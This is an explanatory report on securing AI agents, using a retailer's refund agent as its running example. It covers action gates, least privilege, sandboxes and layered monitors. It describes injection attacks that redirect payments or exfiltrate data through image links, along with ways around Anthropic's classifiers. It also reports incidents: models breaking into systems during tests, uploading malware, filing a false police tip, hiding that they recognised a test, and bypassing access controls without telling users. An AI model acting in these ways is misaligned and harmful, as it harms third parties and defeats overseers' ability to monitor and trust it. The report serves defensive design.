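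Another mistake remained. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the airline's policy allows. The hand-written reference rules contained the same error, so the main measurement counted the wrongful refusals as correct.

With a small open-weight model as the agent, the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's rules fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it. For the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Most of the violations without the gate were changes the customer had not confirmed. If one confirmation may cover several announced changes, the airline's share without the gate is 36.8%, and the shop's share falls from 13.6% to 5.3%.

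The gate did not significantly reduce the share of tasks completed in either domain. But about half of the shop's remaining violations involved two clauses that the translation had left out. A deployer would not notice such a gap from the gate's records, because a missing rule never blocks anything.

NOMOS also reduced the number of successful injection attacks on AgentDojo. The benchmark has no written policies, so Yu, Kim and Choi wrote a page of policies for each of its four settings, partly with the attacks in mind.

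| Setting | Attacks that succeed: no gate | With gate | Tasks completed without attack: no gate | With gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

On the same banking tasks, marking the untrusted text in the prompt lowered the attack success rate only to 36.5%, and repeating the user's request lowered it to 31.9%. Repeating the request did not reduce the number of tasks completed.

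The gate blocks more legitimate tasks when their targets come from sources other than the user. Its central rule allows the agent to act only on people, addresses and files that the user named, with an exception for known payees in banking. In Slack, a workplace chat program, users often ask the agent to open a link that a colleague has posted, and the gate blocks this just as it blocks an attacker's link. The retailer's refund agent acts mainly on orders that the customer names, so a similar rule should block fewer of its legitimate tasks.

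### Permitted actions with bad results

A gate that enforces a rule perfectly can still allow harmful actions that the rule permits. In 8 of 288 attacks on the NOMOS banking agent, the agent followed an injected instruction to make a payment but sent the money to someone the user had paid before. The gate let these payments through because the policy allowed payments to known payees. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the payments totaled $41,250.

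Yu, Kim and Choi also describe, but did not test, an attack in which the attacker sends the user a small payment to appear in the transaction history and so count as a known payee. The approval table for rule (a) needs protection too, because the gate is only as reliable as the records it reads. Even with perfect records, the gate would allow a $480 refund to every customer who falsely reported a broken appliance, because the rule does not require the claim to be true.

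A tool may also do more than its description says. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions with unchanged descriptions. The best set of rules, which used recorded behaviour as well as descriptions, judged 88% of the 16 tools correctly. Adding source code analysis exposed more dangerous behaviour but also rejected more harmless tools. A retailer can mostly avoid this problem by writing its own refund tool instead of installing tools from strangers.

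### Rules about what the model says

Rules (c) and (d), on dangerous advice and flattery, apply to the model's reply. FIDES does not check replies to the user by default, and NOMOS does not cover them at all. Four of the five successful attacks on the NOMOS travel agent only made it recommend a particular place, so there was no tool call to block.

The retailer could treat sending a reply as an action and gate it, but neither rule defines which replies are forbidden, so the gate would have to rely on a fallible classifier.

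For rule (c), a gate can still use facts from outside the conversation. If the order record shows a gas cooker, for example, the gate could send every question about that order to trained staff. This would catch some dangerous questions and many harmless ones, but would miss questions about cookers bought elsewhere. A gate can't do the same for rule (d), even roughly, because no record in the retailer's systems shows which replies are flattering.

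## What is gained and lost by taking capabilities away from the model?

The gate for rule (a) has to receive every refund, look up the right records and apply the rule correctly. The retailer could avoid much of that work by giving its agent a payment credential (a key that identifies the agent to the payment service) limited to $500 in refunds per order. Managers would pay larger refunds through their own login. A forged approval might still lead the agent to promise a customer $900, but the agent could not pay it.

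A filter has to tell forbidden requests from permitted ones, and an attacker needs it to fail only once. A capability restriction avoids this judgement by removing the action for everyone, including people with a good reason to ask for it. The theorems about adversarial prompts, undecidable rules and missing facts limit what a model or checker can get right from its input, but its mistakes can't give an attacker an action that no output can cause. Software still has to enforce the restriction, and a bug in the payment service could defeat it. But the service only has to check what a credential permits, which is much simpler than interpreting a conversation.

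The cost is that a manager who approves a larger refund also has to pay it.

### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, under which every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. The principle limits the damage from attacks, misunderstandings and bugs, because a program or user can't take an action it lacks permission for, whatever the reason for the attempt.

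Applying it means deciding what an agent may do within each system, as well as which systems it may log in to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. A typical account on the retailer's customer database might open every record, while the agent needs only one customer's record for each conversation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar chatbot for a furniture retailer and suggests making customers log in before it can start a return, or blocking its access to all other customers' data for the whole session.

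The table lists restrictions the retailer could adopt, separately or together.

| Capability removed | Violation that becomes impossible | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refunding more than $500 in total per order | Overpaying without approval (rule a) | Paying large refunds that a manager has approved |
| Reading any record except the logged-in customer's | Revealing another customer's record (rule b) | Helping with an order that a relative placed |
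| Sending anything outside the customer's chat window | Emailing a record to an outside address (rule b) | Contacting suppliers and couriers |
| Reading emails, reviews and web pages | Prompt injection through those texts | Answering questions that depend on a supplier's message |
| Writing replies in its own words | Inventing dangerous advice or flattery (rules c and d) | Most open conversation |

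Only removing free-text replies affects rules (c) and (d), which no gate could enforce exactly. An agent that can only choose among replies written by staff cannot make up advice, but it can still choose the wrong reply, such as instructions for an electric oven when the customer has a gas one.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Some capabilities are much more dangerous together than apart. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The theft requires all three, because the attacker's text has to reach the model, the model has to have access to something worth stealing, and there has to be a way to send the data to the attacker. Removing any one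 of them prevents the theft, even if the model obeys every injected instruction.

Willison is suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts.

It can be hard to stop data from leaving, because any tool that makes a web request can carry it out. For example, if an agent displays an image whose web address contains a customer's phone number, loading the image sends the number to whoever runs that website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how an attacker could do this to a customer-service chatbot by tricking a customer into pasting a malicious prompt. The chatbot would then look up the customer's own data and put it in an image address or a link. Taking away the retailer's email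 tool would not stop this, so its chat window would also have to block outside images and links to any site but the retailer's own.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea from stolen data to other harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
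- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers payments and deletions. An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously. It needs at least human approval or another reliable form of validation.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove B by running it without real private data. Letting it send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, restricts C enough to stop the attack.

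The retailer's agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' messages, looks up customer records and pays refunds. Under Meta's rule, it could not pay even a $50 refund on its own. The retailer might count the refund gate as the other form of validation, but the gate does not check whether the customer's fridge is broken.

An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. An injected instruction from a web page may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send out what it reads.

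Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive permissions. A coding agent that reads only trusted text and can change production systems satisfies the rule. It could still delete a production database with no attacker involved, as the agents used by Lemkin and Crane did.

### Designs that fix the actions in advance

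Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. FIDES and CaMeL illustrate two of them: keeping untrusted text away from the model that can call tools, and having a model write a program before it reads any data. The other four are simpler.

With an action selector, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. A customer who asks about a delivery might get a link to their last order. An instruction hidden in the order notes cannot affect the model, because the model never reads them. In one version, software compares each message with a list of expected requests and runs the closest match. A manipulated message could trigger the wrong request on the list, but nothing outside it. However, the agent turns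 away any legitimate request its developers did not foresee.

Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any results. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to John Doe, it plans to read the calendar and then email him. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says but cannot add another action. This pattern does not suit tasks where the model's next step depends on what it finds.

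The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Suppose the retailer wants to know which of 200 supplier emails report a delay. A malicious email could cause a wrong answer about itself, but it could not affect the answers about the other 199 or make the agent send anything. Some tasks, such as working out how several emails contradict each other, are hard to divide this way.

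Context minimisation removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. In the paper's example, someone asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds text meant to get a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the message, and has the model write the quote from the query's results. Deleting the message also removes any harmless details in it, such as when the customer needs the car.

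All of these designs are deliberately less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents that depend on the current class of language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

The actions that remain can still do harm in combination. An assistant that organises files might commit to using only search and move commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The retailer therefore has to consider what an attacker could do with the remaining tools together, including where each can read and write.

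### Sandboxes, network limits and stray credentials

A coding agent needs to run commands that nobody can list in advance, so a fixed list of actions would defeat its purpose. A deployer can instead restrict what those commands can access. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes such a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve hospital networks.

Each agent runs in a sandbox that intercepts its requests to the operating system, so a destructive command should damage only the sandbox. Network rules allow connections only to listed addresses. A development agent, for instance, can reach the model provider, GitHub and a project tracker. If a prompt injection causes it to try to send patient data to an attacker's server, the connection fails.

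A separate program called a credential proxy holds the keys to outside services. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request, so the agent never has a key to leak. But a hijacked agent can still make any request the proxy permits, so the permissions behind each key need to be narrow too.

The sandbox adds little delay. Maiti reports that it adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files takes about 20% to 40% longer, which barely affects response times. The network rules need more upkeep, because outside services change their addresses and developers need exceptions for new ones.

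The paper is better evidence of what such a design involves than of how well it works. Its abstract describes the complete design as implemented, but a later section calls it the "current migration target". The most recent machines in use had firewalls and more logging, but neither the sandbox nor the separate network allowlists. Maiti also claims that the design covers nine of eleven attack patterns from an earlier study, but the claim is based on matching each pattern to a control, not on attacking the finished system. One of the eleven was helpful cooperation between agents, which needed no defence. For two others, impersonation and a poisoned shared document, the only control is a prompt-level rule about what the model should trust, and Maiti calls this layer the most brittle.

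A network allowlist also doesn't stop data from leaking through a service it permits. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read private code as well as public issues, which an attacker can write. It could then publish the code in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). An allowlist that includes GitHub would permit every step. A credential limited to reading a single project would prevent the agent from publishing the code, but also from submitting its own work.

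An agent that finds credentials can completely undo a restriction. Maiti's audit found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file and another agent's credentials in a file that every program on the machine could read. PocketOS lost its database after an agent found a token in an unrelated file. Attackers can also get an agent to look for credentials. Willison reports that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this with a web page containing instructions in one-pixel type, which got Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

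Deployers can reduce this risk by removing keys from everything the agent can read, and by issuing keys that expire quickly and permit very little. Removing stray keys requires finding them first. The company in Maiti's paper used another agent for this, and its ability to log in to all nine machines made it the most valuable target among them. Maiti suggests using ordinary scanning programs instead, or separating the power to find problems from the power to fix them.

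### Backups and undo

When an agent needs a dangerous capability to do its job, the deployer may still be able to make the agent's actions reversible. For example, a deletion tool can move records to an archive that the agent has no permission to empty. A backup protects the data only if the agent's credentials cannot reach it, and they could reach the recent backups that PocketOS lost.

The retailer could hold every refund for 24 hours so that staff have time to cancel it. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their money, and the delay would help only if someone noticed a mistake in time. Similarly, if the retailer keeps backups for 30 days and finds a corrupted record 60 days after the corruption occurred, every backup may contain the error.

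Rules (b) and (c) benefit less because the retailer cannot undo the disclosure of a customer record to an outsider, and a correction may arrive after someone has followed dangerous advice. The retailer could delay outgoing emails, but a chat agent is of little use if it answers a day late.

### Pressure to restore access

People who find a restricted agent less useful have a reason to remove the restrictions. Users can also create a dangerous combination without realising it. Willison's example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, which makes it easy to mix tools from different suppliers. A user who connects one tool that reads private email and another that opens web pages has assembled all three parts of the trifecta, and neither supplier can prevent it.

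Asking for approval before each risky action keeps the capability available, but the interruptions are tiresome. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding tool Claude Code for several subscription plans. Auto mode is more convenient, but users have to accept its classifiers' errors.

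A company can set permissions in accounts that its staff and agents cannot change. It can protect the agent's own instructions in the same way, since agents in the software Maiti studied could edit the files that contained their operating rules. The company also needs a quick way to grant temporary access, or staff may share a more powerful login. The retailer can estimate what it would lose from a restriction before adopting it. If its payment records show that only 1% of refunds exceed $500, it loses little by leaving those to managers. If half do, a gate is probably the better choice.

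### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

A pilot in Utah restricts what an AI can do and reduces human review over time. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. The app asks about a patient's medical history and scans their face. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). It accepts only mild to moderate cases and refers severe or complex ones to a doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

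The list limits how bad a wrong prescription can be. Isotretinoin, a capsule for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects, is not on it. If the software that sends prescriptions accepts only listed products, the AI cannot prescribe isotretinoin, even by mistake or when someone manipulates it. The AI could still choose an unsuitable cream or mistake another condition for acne. Patients with severe acne lose the convenience of the app because they still have to see a doctor.

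Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, sets out the company's three stages of review:

| Stage | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
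| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. In the first stage, two physicians can stop a bad prescription, so a lack of serious harm is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. The second stage tests the AI's own decisions. Even if none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Restricting the AI to topical treatments makes that uncertainty easier to accept than it would be with more dangerous drugs.

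The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes it hard for the company to widen the AI's powers for convenience. The agreement lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal, and every party must sign any change to that proposal. Narrowing what an AI may do can be easier. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Early data from the State of Utah indicated that the system was generally overcautious, but the pilot still dropped one drug from its list, which requires no retraining of the model.

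## What can monitoring add when monitors also make mistakes?

The retailer can put a gate on refunds and take away its agent's email tool, but the agent still has to talk to customers. Any reply could contain dangerous advice or flattery, and no gate can recognise either exactly. For rules against these, the retailer needs monitors, which are people or programs that judge what the agent does and are sometimes wrong.

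A monitor can catch some violations of a rule that nobody can state precisely. It can also stop a violation in progress, and the cases it finds help the retailer fix the cause.

### What monitors examine

Filters check the text that enters or leaves the main model, while other monitors check an agent's actions. Anthropic introduced one of these action monitors after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this monitor as a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It acts at the same point as an action gate, but relies on judgement instead of an exact rule.

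A model can also monitor its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude after each response whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude gives the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures exclude misuse that both Claude and the classifier missed. Still, since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

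A third kind of monitor reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by trained weights and adds the results to get a score, such as how likely the text is to help someone build a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

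A probe gives only a score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating activations into readable text. One model writes a description of the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that every description is true.

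Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

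### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the most detailed figures for deployed filters concern Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, introduced the method, in which developers write a "constitution" describing harmful and permitted content in ordinary language, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for the filters. If the definition of harm changes, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples. The 2025 system used one filter to check the user's messages and another to check the response as the model wrote it. It refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

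Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around this design. In the first, an attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking program and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In the second, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavourings", so the output filter doesn't flag it. Both work because each filter checks only one side of the conversation.

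They therefore built a filter that reads the response together with the message that prompted it. To reduce the cost, they put a smaller filter in front of it and later replaced the smaller filter with a probe. The table compares these systems with their own version of the 2025 design. An attack counts as high-risk if, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, it gets an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

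| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both sides | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in added computation. If the paper's version of the 2025 design added about 23% to the computation required, as the original did, the final system adds less than 1%.

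The improvement in false refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38%, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the new design. These rates also count refusals of harmful requests, so they are upper limits on the rate of false refusals.

The evidence for greater security is also limited because it rests on a single successful attack. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although attackers learn from their failures.

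In a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges produced earlier by human attackers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. Combining it with a filter reduced this rate further.

Even so, one high-risk attack in about 1,700 hours of work by people paid to find them is a strong result. But the attackers had to find a method that worked on most of the eight questions. That standard is too lenient for the retailer's rule (b), on customer records, because a single leaked record breaks the rule.

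### Rare violations and false alarms

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the retailer's agent takes a million actions, of which 10 break a rule. A monitor catches 97% of violations and raises a false alarm on 5% of permitted actions. These are close to the rates at which PolicyGym's trained filter blocked or flagged individual calls. The expected numbers are:

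- true alarms: 0.97 × 10 = 9.7
- false alarms: 0.05 × 999,990 ≈ 50,000

Only about one alarm in 5,000 is genuine. A violation is about 19 times as likely after an alarm (0.97 / 0.05), but violations are so rare that the action is still almost certainly harmless. At two minutes per alarm, the retailer's staff would spend about 1,670 hours finding nine or ten violations.

Improving detection from 97% to 100% would add less than one true alarm, while reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would save about 1,500 hours.

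The retailer can also reduce false alarms by monitoring only risky actions, such as refunds just under the $500 limit. If all 10 violations occur among 20,000 risky actions, monitoring only those gives about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 104 is genuine. Gates and capability restrictions also reduce the amount of monitoring needed, because they make some violations impossible.

### Screening in stages

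Another solution is to send the alarms to a second, more careful monitor. Suppose it recognises 95% of the violations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions.

| Stage | Violations still flagged | Harmless actions still flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before monitoring | 10 | 999,990 |
| After the first monitor | 9.7 | 50,000 |
| After the second monitor | 9.2 | 500 |

About one alarm in 55 is now genuine, and the staff review roughly 510 cases instead of 50,000. The more expensive monitor examines only 5% of the actions. The tradeoff is that the second stage misses about half a violation on average.

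The first monitor should be sensitive, because later stages check only what it flags. Its false alarms use computing time but do not interrupt customers. The second monitor may also wrongly flag more than 1% of the harmless cases it receives, since the first monitor has already misclassified them. If it wrongly flags 20% of them, 10,000 false alarms remain.

Cunningham and colleagues found similar proportions when they ran Anthropic's final system on a month of production traffic, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 would be inspected more closely and 500 would be refused.

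Auditors can use stages too. After Claude's break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did). It first selected the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken a person more than 70 working years at one minute per transcript.

The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so this search may have missed others.

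### When a second layer helps

In staged screening, every stage has to flag an action before the retailer treats it as a violation, so each stage adds missed cases. With layers of defence, any one layer can stop an action. A violation then gets through two layers with probability

P(first layer misses) × P(second layer misses, given that the first missed).

If two layers each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, 1% of violations get through. If the second layer instead misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through. If both always miss the same violations, the second adds no protection. Adding a layer also increases false alarms, so two independent layers that each block 5% of harmless actions together block 9.75%.

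Layers are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters, which read the conversation from outside the main model, with a probe, which reads that model's activations. The probe's scores were less correlated with a filter's than two filters' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a small filter also stopped more attacks than combining two filters, even though the second filter took far more compute to run than a probe.

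Two small filters could both fail on a message that takes too much computation to decode, the weakness that Ball and colleagues studied. Layers can also fail together if they rely on the same false statement. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads such reasoning. It caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because it treated as true the model's claim that nothing real was at stake.

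Other safeguards did better in replays of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The classifiers that look for prohibited hacking in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. None of these safeguards was active in the original tests, where Anthropic had largely relied on the test environment having no internet access. A configuration mistake removed that protection. Because the replays covered only a few known incidents, they do not establish how well the safeguards would handle a new one.

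For the retailer, a second model that reads the same emails as the agent might accept the same forged approval, while a check against the approval table would reject it. Attackers make independence harder to achieve because they can look for messages that get past every layer. Even if two monitors rarely make the same mistake in ordinary traffic, an attacker may find a message that both miss.

### Approval fatigue

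A person who approves an action may know something that neither the agent nor an automated monitor does, such as whether a manager agreed to a refund. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent products, 15 of which ask users to approve some actions as they arise. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file change or command.

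People who see too many approval requests may stop reading them. Wang, Li and Tian compare this to browser security and cite research in which users clicked through more than 90% of warnings about insecure connections. This is only indirect evidence about agents, since a browser warning is different from a request to delete a file. But people have a similar incentive to approve agents' requests without reading them. If one request in a thousand is harmful, approving everything is the right decision 99.9% of the time.

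Products often offer an "always allow" button to reduce interruptions. Wang, Li and Tian point out that each click permanently widens what the agent may do, and that nothing systematically narrows it again.

Specialist reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. It reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic has not attributed these mistakes to fatigue. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

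The retailer can protect its managers' attention by requiring approval only for refunds over $500. If its agent handles 2,000 refunds a week and 1% exceed that amount, a manager reviews 20 requests instead of 2,000. Each request should show the order and payment history from the retailer's own records, because a manager who reads only the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

### Detection time

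The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how long a violation can go unnoticed. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and the model submitted the tip on July 18, 2026. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip.

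The website's safeguard, not Anthropic's, kept the tip from detectives. They could otherwise have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone warned them.

One break-in took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Before these incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

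Sampling catches repeated violations much more reliably than isolated ones. If the retailer reviews a random 10% of conversations, it will miss a single violation 90% of the time, even if its reviewers never make a mistake. If the same violation occurs in 50 conversations, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. A weekly sample may be enough for rule (d), because one flattering reply does little harm and frequent flattery will show up in the sample.

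Rule (c), on dangerous advice, needs faster monitoring. Suppose an error in a help article leads the agent to tell 40 customers a day to reset their ovens in an unsafe way. A weekly review might find the problem after 280 customers have received the advice, and a daily review after 40. A filter that checks each reply before the customer sees it could stop the first unsafe reply, but it would also delay every reply and block some safe ones. For rule (b), finding a leak quickly lets the retailer warn the customer and prevent further leaks.

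### Using alarms to make repairs

Developers can use a confirmed violation to help prevent later ones. Cunningham and colleagues redesigned their filters after attackers exposed the weakness of reading each side of a conversation separately. Zhang and colleagues used conversations that Claude had flagged to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. After the false police tip and similar cases, Anthropic began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

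The right fix depends on the cause of the failure. If a monitor detects that the retailer's agent paid a refund through the accounts database, the retailer should remove the agent's access to that database. If the monitor detects that the agent copied an unsafe answer from a help article, someone should correct the article. Flattery is harder to fix at the source, but the retailer can add confirmed examples of it to its tests and rerun the tests whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

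## Do the results justify moving effort away from prompts, and how far?

Suppose the retailer has one month of engineering time to spend on its agent. It could use the month to reword and test the system prompt, or to build the refund gate and narrow the agent's permissions. Many security researchers would choose the gate and the permissions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. No prompt-level rule is exact.
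2. Attackers, or the sheer volume of use, will find the gaps.
3. Some controls outside the model have smaller gaps.
4. Effort should therefore move from prompts to those controls.

The theorems support only the claim that prompt-level rules are inexact. The rest depends on measurement, and on what violations and controls cost.

### How well the argument holds

The theorems do not fully prove even that a prompt cannot enforce a rule exactly. Each covers particular kinds of model, input or rule, so a commercial model might still follow some simple rule on every input it can read. But nobody has shown how to prove that a commercial model does this, and a single failure would disprove it. Testers still get occasional failures from the most resistant models, so a deployer should assume that some inputs will make the model break the rule.

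The theorems don't establish how long an attacker needs to find a prompt that breaks a rule. In tests, attack success rates have ranged from well under 1% to over 90%. With enough traffic, violations can also happen without an attacker. If one conversation in a million breaks a rule by accident, a service with a million conversations a day should expect about one violation a day.

Ordinary technical faults can also lead an agent to break rules. Baracaldo cites a 2026 study by Rishi Jha and colleagues, who gave agents simulated everyday errors like a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs with such an error, the agent did something dangerous, such as getting around access controls. In over half of those cases, it never told the user. The researchers created the errors on purpose, so the figure does not measure how often agents misbehave in normal work.

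Some controls outside the model do have smaller gaps, but not all do. In the PolicyGym tests, one ready-made filter missed more than twice as many violations as an agent with the rules in its prompt. Poireault reports a warning from the security researcher Ariel Fogel that lists of permitted commands made some attacks easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed. Fogel also warned that in other attacks, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

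The conclusion that effort should move away from prompts applies only after the basic rules are written. In PolicyGym, a few lines of rules prevented about 85% of the violations. Hardly any other control prevents so many with so little work, so the retailer should write those lines whatever else it does. It then has to decide whether another rewording would prevent more loss than a gate.

### The expected loss from attacks

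Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for comparing controls. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that such a use produces a forbidden result that gets past the defences, and λ the smallest loss from such a result. If no use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least

ασλ.

They assume these quantities rather than deriving them from their theorems. The bound also holds for decidable rules, so the case for outside controls would be just as strong without any proof about undecidability.

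Suppose the retailer's agent handles a million uses a day, can open the whole customer database and can email anyone. Let α be 10⁻⁴, σ be 0.01 and λ be $50,000, the cost of a leaked customer list. Then 100 uses a day are hostile, and one of them succeeds on average. The expected loss is at least five cents per use, or $50,000 a day.

The retailer could lower σ with a better prompt or model. It could also limit the agent to the logged-in customer's record, so that a successful attack leaks only one record, at a cost of, say, $500. The table compares these changes, including their effect if attackers later find a method that works half the time.

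| Situation | σ | λ | Minimum expected loss per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 1% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Better prompt halves the success rate | 0.5% | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Better model and prompt cut it tenfold | 0.1% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Access to one record only | 1% | $500 | $500 |
| Full access, new attack method | 50% | $50,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Access to one record only, new attack method | 50% | $500 | $25,000 |

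A hundredfold cut in σ would save as much as a hundredfold cut in λ, but the retailer can be much surer of the cut in λ because the database enforces it whatever the attacker writes. The retailer can only estimate σ from tests, and that estimate can suddenly become outdated. In Anthropic's coding tests, a stronger attacker raised the success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9%.

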